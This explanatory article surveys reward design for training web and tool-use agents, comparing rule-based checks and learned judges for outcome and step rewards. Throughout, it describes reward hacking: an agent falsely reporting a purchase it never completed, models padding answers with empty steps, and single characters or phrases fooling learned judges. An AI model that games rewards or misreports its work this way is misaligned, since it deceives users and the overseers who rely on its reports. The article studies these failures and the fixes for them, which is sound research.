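# Learned Success Judges for Web and Tool-Use Agents, and Whether They Make Outcome Rewards as Easy to Game as Step Rewards

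## What are outcome rewards, step rewards, rule-based checks and learned judges?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. It receives a user's request and a screenshot or text version of the current page, outputs an action such as clicking or typing, receives the resulting page, and continues until it ends the attempt with a message to the user. A tool-use agent does the same with other software, such as an airline's booking system that it reaches through function calls. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. When no simple program can check whether the agent did what the user asked, developers often use a second language model to score the attempt. The agent may then learn to produce attempts that the second model wrongly scores as successful, instead of learning to do the task.

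*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 910 web tasks built on its own copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. One task asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box from a given category. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that found the right box, put it in the cart and stopped, telling the user it had found the cheapest cereal. The language model judging the attempt wrongly counted the cereal as bought. In a worse case, the agent itself could stop at the cart and report a purchase.

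### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities set by its internal weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a run, and something outside the model returns a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-reward runs more probable and those of low-reward runs less probable, which doesn't require showing the model a correct run.

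"Well-rewarded" needs a point of comparison. Older methods train an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems, does without that network. It samples several runs at the same task and compares each with the group's average. If run *i* earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

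$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage makes the run's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less so. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose an agent makes four runs at the cereal task. One buys the right box, one leaves it in the cart but reports a purchase, and two get lost in the search results and give up. Accurate scoring gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The real purchase gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three runs get −0.58 each. Now suppose the scorer mistakes the cart run for a purchase. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces the false report as strongly as the real purchase, and it reinforces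 the real purchase less than before.

Some recent work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts the mean but skips the division, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. *VeriGate* (2026) points out two properties that hold either way. Every step in a run receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a successful purchase gets as much credit as the click that placed the order. And if all runs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Four cart runs that all pass as purchases would therefore leave the habit unchanged.

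### When the reward comes, and who gives it

An outcome reward arrives once per run and depends on whether the agent accomplished the task. A step reward, which papers usually call a process reward, arrives at individual steps within the run. On the cereal task, a step reward could credit the agent for sorting the list by price and give it nothing for opening the wrong category. GRPO works with either. In the step version in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scores each reasoning step, and the method normalises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

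Both outcome rewards and step rewards can come from a rule-based check or a learned judge. A rule-based check is a program that applies a fixed test, such as matching an answer or reading a database. A learned judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, used to assess whether a run or a step was good. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, separates reward models trained on labelled comparisons from general language models that are only prompted to act as judges. Both count as learned judges here because both use a neural network to estimate whether the run or step was good.

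Outcome rewards and step rewards both exist in rule-based and learned forms. People often confuse the distinction between outcome and step rewards with the one between rules and learned judges, which is easy to do because the well-known outcome rewards in maths training were rules and the well-known step rewards were trained models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) compares rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and process reward models as three options, though it also notes that a rule can be as coarse or as fine as its designer makes it.

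In maths, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applies a rule-based check once per run. The model writes its final answer in a set format so that a program can compare it with the known answer. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a web agent on live sites and uses GPT-4.1 as a learned judge, which provides the outcome reward by deciding after each run whether the agent completed the task. A learned judge can also score each step. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to turn a request into a checklist of subgoals and then score each action by the probability that the items are done, with half credit for items in progress.

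Rules can also check individual steps. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach on three puzzle games in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search program finds the shortest solutions from the current position. A move that begins one of these solutions earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal or unreadable move earns −1. The scoring uses no learned model. A small language model trained with a similar scheme for Sudoku solved 80.6% of test puzzles, compared with 29.0% after GRPO with outcome rewards only, though the two methods were not matched for computation. This approach requires a program that can already solve the task.

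| | Once per run (outcome reward) | At each step (step reward) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based check** | A program compares the final maths answer with the known one (*DeepSeek-R1*) | A solver scores each move in a puzzle (Yuan and colleagues) |
| **Learned judge** | GPT-4.1 decides whether a browsing run succeeded (Yang and colleagues) | A trained model scores each web action against a checklist (Kim and colleagues) |

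A single system can use a learned judge for one kind of reward and rules for the other, and the pairing can differ from the one maths would suggest. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that gets its outcome reward from a learned judge and its step reward mostly from rules. A decision tree penalises an action that fails to execute. It passes the action if the page address changed or the click landed on something clickable, and penalises it if the screen stayed exactly the same. Only the remaining cases go to a vision-language model, which decides whether the action made progress. These rules take little compute and leave little room for dispute, but passing them shows very little about whether an action was right. A click on the most expensive cereal would pass even if the task were to buy the cheapest.

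Tool use has a similar limit. Bhat (2026) observes in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a program can check at every step whether a tool call matches the tool's declared signature. Whether it was the right tool for what the user meant is a question of meaning, and Bhat concedes that such questions are hard to specify completely in formal terms.

### What a rule and a judge look at

The rule for the cereal task would be modeled on one that Koh and colleagues used for a nearly identical request, to buy the least expensive red blanket in a category. Their check opens the page of the latest order and looks for a particular product code and the word "Red". The cereal version would look for the code of the cheapest box. An agent that stops at the cart creates no order, so it fails the check regardless of what it claims in its closing message. *WebArena* (2023), the benchmark that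 VisualWebArena grew out of, also uses programs that read a site's database or page contents.

This works because the researchers own the shop. They know in advance which box is cheapest, the price doesn't change, and they can open the order page. On a live site, an outside developer would have to find the right product again whenever prices changed, and might not be able to see the order.

A judge doesn't need this preparation. The judges that Lù and colleagues designed receive the request, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the final page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page originally meant for assistive software such as screen readers). The judge has to notice from these that the last page shows a cart and that no confirmation appeared. It can do this for a shop it has never seen. But part of the judge's evidence is text the agent wrote, which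 training can change, whereas the agent can satisfy the order-page check only by placing an order.

### False positives, precision and recall

We measure a judge or rule by comparing its verdicts with true success, which means that the user's request was in fact fulfilled, as careful human inspection would find. In an invented example of 100 runs at the cereal task, the agent bought the right box in 40, stopped at the cart but reported a purchase in 20, and failed in some obvious way in the other 40. The judge passes 36 of the correct purchases, 15 of the cart runs and none of the obvious failures, for a total of 51 runs.

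The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. Precision is the share of passed runs that are true successes, 36 out of 51, or about 71%. Recall is the share of true successes that the judge passes, 36 out of 40, or 90%. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision, arguing that failed runs the judge passes add noise to training, while a missed success mostly wastes a good run. A rule can show the opposite pattern from this judge, with high precision and lower recall. If two boxes tie for cheapest and the check lists only one code, the rule never passes a cart run but rejects some correct purchases.

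Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. Suppose a weaker agent buys the right box in only 10 runs out of 100, and the judge still passes 90% of true successes and 25% of failures. On average, it passes 9 successes and 22.5 failures, so precision drops from 71% to about 29%. Precision measured on one agent's runs is therefore a weak guide to the same judge's precision on another agent's runs, or on the same agent's runs at a different stage of training.

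### Reward hacking

A judge that passes one cart run has made an error. Reward hacking is behaviour that training strengthens because it raises the measured reward without raising true success. In the invented example, the judge passes 15 of every 20 runs that stop at the cart. If an agent learned to stop there every time, its pass rate would rise from 51% to 75% while its true success fell from 40% to zero. The judge's false positive rate would rise from 25% to 75% without any change to the judge. An agent that always made the purchase would pass 90% of the time, so on average the judge still rewards real success more than stopping at the cart. Training could settle on either behaviour, depending on which one it finds and reinforces first.

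Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A true reward and a proxy, the reward actually used in training, are hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

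So an incomplete reward isn't necessarily hackable when the choice of behaviours is limited. But the same paper proves that once all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, any proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. This shows that hacking is possible, but not that a given training process will find the bad policy.

Rules can be imperfect measures of success, just as judges can. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats rule-based checks as one more kind of proxy, since a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. For example, if an agent is asked to order cereal, a check that only looks for the right product code in the latest order would pass the agent even if it had ordered ten other things as well.

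### The argument from maths to the web

Still, many practitioners regard learned rewards as the easier ones to game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the reason simply: a learned reward is an approximation, and the model in training can find its holes. That concern led the developers of *DeepSeek-R1* to avoid neural reward models for reasoning tasks and rely on rules. On the open web, Yang and colleagues note, tasks often lack a reliable rule-based check. Together these points suggest an argument against carrying the preference for outcome rewards over from maths to web agents:

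1. Under heavy training, models learn to game learned rewards.
2. Maths outcomes need no learned reward, because a program can check the final answer.
3. So maths training should use outcome rewards alone and leave out learned step rewards.
4. Many outcomes on web and tool-use tasks do need a learned reward, because no adequate rule-based check exists.
5. So on those tasks the preference for outcome rewards over step rewards loses its ground.

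## Why did maths training give up learned step rewards?

The first three steps of that argument describe what happened in maths. The best-known account is *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using two rule-based rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward used the answer check already described or, for programming problems, a set of test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

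### What DeepSeek rejected

The developers refused to use any neural reward model for reasoning, "whether outcome-based or process-based". They chose rules instead, rejecting learned judges of whole answers as well as learned step rewards. Maths training came to use outcome rewards because the outcome was the part that a rule could check.

The only case of reward hacking that *DeepSeek-R1* shows in a graph came from a learned reward for whole replies. For general requests such as writing, where no rule applies, the developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. When they used its scores as a reward in training, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They then limited such rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage.

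An appendix lists process reward models among the attempts that failed. The account is one paragraph long and gives no measurements, and the developers add that their failures don't prove the approach can't work. They did find such models useful for picking the best of several finished answers. Their objections to training with them are of different kinds, and only some depend on hacking:

| Objection in *DeepSeek-R1* | Does it depend on hacking? | Does it also apply to a learned outcome reward? |
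|---|---|---|
| It is hard to say what counts as one step of reasoning | No | No |
| It is hard to label a step as right or wrong: automatic labels are poor and human labels don't scale | No | No, since only the whole answer needs a label |
| The benefit is small for the extra computation | No | Possibly |
| Retraining the reward model costs computation and complicates training | Partly, since hacking is one reason to retrain | Yes |
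| The model in training learns to hack it | Yes | Yes |

The first two objections would favour outcome rewards even if nobody had ever seen a model hack a reward. For web agents, defining a step is easy because a browsing run is already divided into actions, but deciding whether a particular click was right can still be hard.

The rejection of learned rewards also had an exception. The developers report that two kinds of reward resisted hacking in their experience: rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. They recommend the second only for short, well-defined answers. They used it themselves to select examples for supervised training, with their earlier model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. This is a mild test because, although the judge's mistakes let some bad examples through, the model being trained doesn't get thousands of updates in which to learn to produce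 answers the judge wrongly accepts.

### Padding an answer with empty steps

Other researchers have published the measurements that DeepSeek's paragraph lacks. The earliest covered here, from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), predate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with PPO, the older method that uses an additional network to predict rewards. A rule checked the final answer in every run, and they added either a learned outcome reward or a learned step reward.

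A larger model labelled steps for the step reward by continuing each partial solution eight times. If any of the eight reached the right answer, the step counted as correct. This takes few resources, but it measures whether a solution can still reach the right answer, and a pointless step usually doesn't change that.

The table shows accuracy on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition maths problems, when the model always picks its most probable next token.

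| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% |
| Answer check | 30.58% |
| Answer check + learned outcome reward | 30.57% |
| Answer check + learned step reward | 11.16% |
| Answer check + bounded step reward | 31.44% |

The step reward left the model far worse than before training. The 11.16% accuracy comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy got worse later. The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Eventually it wrote single words and emoji, which still scored above zero. The rewards for this reply added up to about 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

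Gao and colleagues fixed this in two ways. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and cuts anything above zero down to zero, so that a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The second fix, which they call Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. If $s_k$ is the score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to

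$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

where the last step gets no step reward because the answer check covers it. Everything after $s_k$ cancels, so further steps add nothing. With both fixes, the step reward improved on the answer check by 0.86 percentage points. That is a gain, but a small one for the trouble of training and running a second model, which fits DeepSeek's complaint about overhead.

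The learned outcome reward was always used alongside an answer check with five times its weight, so a wrong answer that scored well on the learned reward still lost the larger reward from the check. The table therefore doesn't show that learned outcome rewards are safe and learned step rewards are not. The researchers explain the unchanged accuracy by saying that the learned reward had nothing to add when the true result was already available. On a web task without a rule-based check, the learned reward would be the only one.

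### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step judge on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then used its scores as the only reward for about 8,000 maths problems, with no check on the final answer. They blame the usual collapse on the way training combines the scores. Standard reinforcement learning and the step version of GRPO both credit a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues instead give the lowest score in the solution to every step up to and including the one that received it, and no credit to later steps.

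Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, while another reply has ten sentences about how one might approach the problem, each scoring 0.8, and never solves it. Summing the scores gives 2.4 for the solution and 8 for the empty plan, and an eleventh such sentence would add another 0.8. Taking the minimum gives 0.7 and 0.8, and an eleventh sentence would add nothing. The minimum removes the reward for length but doesn't correct the judge's scores, so the empty plan still rates slightly above the solution.

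Both effects appeared in training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the summed version collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average over five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. The minimum version stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. It also needed only about 30% as many steps as that training to reach a given accuracy.

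Then, around training step 270, the model began to game the minimum version as well, replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The step judge reads from left to right and scores each step of a reply without access to what follows, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when nothing came after it. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step rewards alone and call it inevitable with judges of this design. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with the same number of replies per step, 512, so a reward that holds up for only 270 wouldn't have been much use there, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

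Combining the minimum version with answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented the hacking and gave the best average, 53.3%.

Nearly all of the combined version's lead over answer checks alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined version averaged about 46% and answer checks alone about 45%. The combined version also led on both of the other starting models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

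A rule-based answer check didn't always protect training either. In another experiment with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, highly repetitive replies that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Scoring such replies as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

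These experiments separate two faults. The first is that summing step scores lets a model earn more reward by adding steps, which combining the scores differently can fix. Agents can exploit this too, since a browsing run can always include one more click. The second is that the judge gives high scores to worthless text, which no way of combining scores can fix. A judge that scores a whole answer once avoids only the first fault.

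### Step rewards since 2025

Maths researchers haven't dropped learned step rewards entirely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents them as a way to tell a model which parts of a long solution helped, but warns that the model may learn to sound correct and become less reliable. A good reason to want them comes from a 2022 comparison, cited in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), in which training on final answers alone often produced faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and supervising the steps substantially reduced the errors. The same paper describes the effect of adding step rewards to rule-checked training as an open question, because recent studies have almost exclusively rewarded the final answer.

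The choice of models limits what we can conclude from the experiments above. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models don't. Cheng and colleagues' main results come from a Qwen2.5-Math model. If almost any reward improves such a model, a near-tie between step rewards and answer checks is weak evidence that the two are equally good, though the choice of model is less likely to explain the collapses.

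### When a model grades the final answer

Maths training comes closest to the web agent's situation when a learned judge decides whether the final answer is right. Researchers tried this because rules reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from four maths datasets. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or three hours with 180 minutes. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

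*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes similar trouble with unusual formatting and with problems that have several answers. By 2026, some maths training had moved to learned judges for this reason. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses one for both training and evaluation, and reports that a strong judge matters most where answers are difficult to verify. So the argument's second step, that maths outcomes need no learned reward, holds for short numerical answers but is weaker for answers that are harder to verify.

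Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A rule checked each answer first, and a learned judge checked only the answers the rule rejected. With a small general-purpose model as the judge, average accuracy on maths benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone, and there was no sign of hacking.

Next they trained the judge on examples of correct verdicts. On the answers that the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, while scores from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, showed no similar improvement and later fell steeply. The model was getting reward for answers that were just a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, because the judge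 accepted them. The best version of the model scored 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule alone.

Putting a rule in front of the judge gives no protection against this. Gibberish fails the rule and therefore goes straight to the judge.

The untrained judge's clean training run may have been luck. When the researchers fed it empty symbols directly, it accepted them 23.6% of the time, not far below the trained judge's 29.5%. They suspect the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a clean run depends as much on that model as on the judge.

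Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, met the same problem with a much larger judge. They were using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check answers against known correct ones when training collapsed. Replies had shrunk to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a single space and a single colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted these strings and how well the same judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

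| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty replies, such as a single colon, more than four times as often. Testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary answers are rarely empty. A model in training, however, will produce empty replies if the judge rewards them. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well reject these particular strings.

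The two studies got very different results for one judge, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted only 1.2% of attacks on average in Huang and colleagues' tests, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it accepted 87.6% of empty replies on grade-school maths and 78.7% on MATH. The questions, attack strings and prompts all differed, and the prompt may matter most. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed the judge only the reply and the known answer, those rates fell to zero and 2.8%. Huang and colleagues had added the question to the prompt when they used trained judges, which could partly explain why their trained judge was hacked and the untrained one wasn't.

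Among the other fixes, training on bad examples worked well in static tests. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled it incorrect, and added it to the judge's training data. As the last two rows of the table show, training on the 160,000 graded answers had already produced most of the resistance, and the new examples removed most of the remaining vulnerability. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. On grade-school maths, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of empty replies from 12.8% to 87.6%.

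Huang and colleagues had the most success with a judge called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first. They argue that an attacker can steer written reasoning. The larger version of xVerify accepted about 1% or less of each main type of attack, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is one run with one model, but it shows that training against a learned outcome reward doesn't have to lead to hacking.

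All of these judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it. A judge can do this without seeing the question only because it has the correct answer. A judge of a web agent's run usually has no such answer, so it has to work out from the request and the agent's record what success would have looked like.

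## How is success on a web or tool-use task decided?

When researchers build the websites or databases an agent works on, they can often supply something like the known answer to a maths problem, and a program compares each run with it. On most live websites, developers use judges instead.

### Checking by rule

*WebArena* has 812 tasks, and the method of checking success depends on the type of task. If the user wants information, a program compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. The program may require an exact match, or only that the reply contain certain strings, such as a customer's name and email address. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as one for a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct reply is "N/A". If the user wants the agent to navigate to a page or change something, the program finds the relevant web address, page element or database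 record and looks for keywords in it.

The table applies four common kinds of check to the run that leaves the right cereal in the cart and reports a purchase.

| Kind of check | Example | Verdict on the cart run |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The reply must be "Samantha Jones", the customer with the most cancellations | Passes if the reply names the right box |
| Final address | The agent must end on the list of merge requests assigned to the user | Fails if the check expects the order confirmation page |
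| Page content | The newest post must be in the "nyc" forum and contain "a car in NYC" | Fails, because no order page lists the box |
| Database state | The order's status must now be "refunded" | Fails, because the database has no new order |

Of these methods, only answer matching relies on the agent's own words. This is reasonable when the user asked a question, because the words are the result, but it would be a poor choice for a purchase.

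Even these "rule-based" benchmarks use some learned judging, so their scores may depend partly on a judge. A correct reply can take many forms ("2h58min" or "2 hour 58 minutes"), so for some tasks *WebArena* uses GPT-4 to decide whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark with the same scheme, uses GPT-4o. The model compares the reply with a correct answer, as the maths judges did, so its task is fairly narrow. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a scoring setup for WebArena that combines address and page checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

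Tool-use benchmarks can check a whole database. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and its successor, τ²-bench, adds a phone company. One language model plays the customer, while the agent looks up and changes records through function calls. A program then compares the resulting database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the match as strict. This would catch an agent that ordered ten other things along with the cereal, which a search for one product code would miss.

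A strict comparison works only when a task has one acceptable result. Real customers don't phrase their requests to guarantee this, but *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that the instructions in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks are written to do so.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) generated the checks for its phone company tasks together with the tasks. The tasks are built from small problems, each with code that causes it (turning on airplane mode), code that fixes it, and code that tests the outcome (checking whether the service is connected). A program combined these problems into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each task stayed unsolved until every fix was in place. The benchmark also allows plain-language conditions that no database query can check, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", but the phone company tasks don't use any.

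*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) extended rule-based checks to ordinary desktop software. The agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can inspect and reset. When it finishes, a script written for that task checks the result, for example by reading the browser's cookies to see whether the agent deleted Amazon's, or a saved spreadsheet to see whether the table is right. Some scripts give partial credit, and an agent can also earn the reward by correctly declaring a task impossible. This took a lot of work, with nine of the researchers annotating 369 tasks that needed 134 different evaluation functions.

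Researchers still build new benchmarks this way. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers desktop and mobile systems, uses programs that parse office documents and inspect application databases. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that WebArena Verified, a revised version of WebArena, replaced the original checks with one for the agent's reply and one for the browser's network traffic.

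### Why rules break down on live websites

Live websites change, so a rule that was correct when written can become wrong. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real sites, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. Mind2Web-Live, a smaller set derived from Mind2Web, checks whether the agent passes through certain addresses or page elements, so a site redesign can make a correct run fail the check. Question answering has the same problem. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop questions from a live-web benchmark because the reference pages had disappeared or no longer contained the evidence.

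A program can check a task even if the correct answer changes over time. For tasks such as reporting how many citations a paper has, Xie and colleagues' scripts fetch the current number at scoring time and compare it with the agent's result. A script could look up today's cereal prices in the same way, but it would need separate code for each shop, and something would still have to recognise a cartoon character on a box.

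Another difficulty is that many requests have more than one good result. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing the prices and specifications of two AirPods models, where many different replies would satisfy the user. AssistantBench, another live-web benchmark, avoids this by including only questions whose answer is a single string that doesn't change over time. Xue and colleagues point out that this excludes anything requiring current information and any task where the user wants an action rather than an answer.

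Developers also can't access the order records of a shop they don't run. They can still record the browser's traffic, as WebArena Verified does, but they would have to learn which request places an order on each site.

All of these problems get worse with scale. Bai and colleagues' training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, which would require more than 100,000 evaluation functions at *OSWorld*'s ratio of functions to tasks. They had GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a successful run must establish. The rubric for finding an upcoming concert by a prize-winning pianist, for example, lists nine facts, including the date, the venue and a link to the pianist's performance in the competition final. This approach still relies on a model both to write the rubric and to apply it.

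### What the judges see

A judge needs evidence from the run, but a long run produces more than a model can easily read. The main judge designs differ mostly in which evidence they leave out.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, gave their judge the user's request, the list of actions and only the last screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots had not helped in initial tests, probably because the models of the time handled long inputs badly. In one version, GPT-4V, a vision-language model, looks at the screenshot, writes out its reasoning and returns success or failure. In another, a smaller vision model describes the screenshot, and a text-only model reasons from the description and the actions.

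The researchers withheld the user's request from the model that writes the description. When given the request, the model was more likely to describe things that would have suited the task but weren't on the page. For example, a model told that the user wants a cartoon character may report one on a plain box.

On the cereal task, this judge has a fair chance of catching the run that stops at the cart, since the last screen shows a cart and the action list contains no order. It is less likely to catch an agent that orders the second-cheapest box instead of the cheapest, because the last screen is a genuine order confirmation and the prices of the other boxes appeared several screens earlier.

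The same judge can produce step rewards. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with iPhone software, the judge read the whole run and sorted every action into one of three classes: the task is now complete, the action made progress, or the action didn't help. Whether the reward is an outcome reward or a step reward depends only on what the developer asks the model.

The judge for WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, uses nearly the opposite evidence. According to Xue and colleagues, it receives all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. It can compare prices in the earlier search results to check whether the agent chose the second-cheapest box, but a long run may contain more images than the model can take in. The cart run is also more likely to fool this judge, because the judge sees the agent's claim to have bought the cereal. If the last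 screenshot shows a checkout form, the judge can't consult an action list to see whether the agent pressed the order button.

Xue and colleagues designed their own judge, WebJudge, to avoid both problems. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the request and lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy. For the cereal these might be the category, the cartoon character, the lowest price and a completed order.
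2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots at or above a threshold go forward.
3. A model reads the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and because final answers often contained made-up claims, which led to worse verdicts. The false purchase report is therefore not part of the evidence, so the agent can't gain by wording it more persuasively.

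The earlier steps can still go wrong. If the list of key points treats "buy" as "add to cart", the cart run satisfies every point. If the selection drops the page that showed a cheaper box, the last step can't recover it. Leaving out the answer can also hide a failure when the answer is what the user wanted. If the user had asked for the price of the cheapest cereal, an agent could open the right page, report the wrong price and still look successful from the screenshots and actions.

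Rating every screenshot also takes a lot of compute, so Xue and colleagues trained a smaller model to do it. Judging a run then takes two calls to a large model, however long the run is.

These three judges are mostly general models following a prompt. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model specifically to give verdicts. The model reads the request, the past actions and the HTML (the underlying code) of the final page, and writes no reasoning. The reward is 1 if the model assigns a higher probability to "YES" than to "NO" as its next word, and 0 otherwise.

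The training labels for this judge came from rule-based checks. Qi and colleagues took tasks from WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena with training examples, reworded them, changed details such as product names, and adjusted the checks to match. They collected agents' runs on these tasks and trained the judge to reproduce the checks' verdicts. It agreed with the checks on about 80% of test runs. They wanted the judge to work on tasks that have no checks, but a judge trained this way can also learn the checks' mistakes.

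It would struggle with the cereal for a simpler reason. HTML refers to an image without showing its contents, so this judge can't check for the cartoon character unless the page's text mentions it. Like Pan and colleagues' judge, it also doesn't receive the earlier pages with the other prices.

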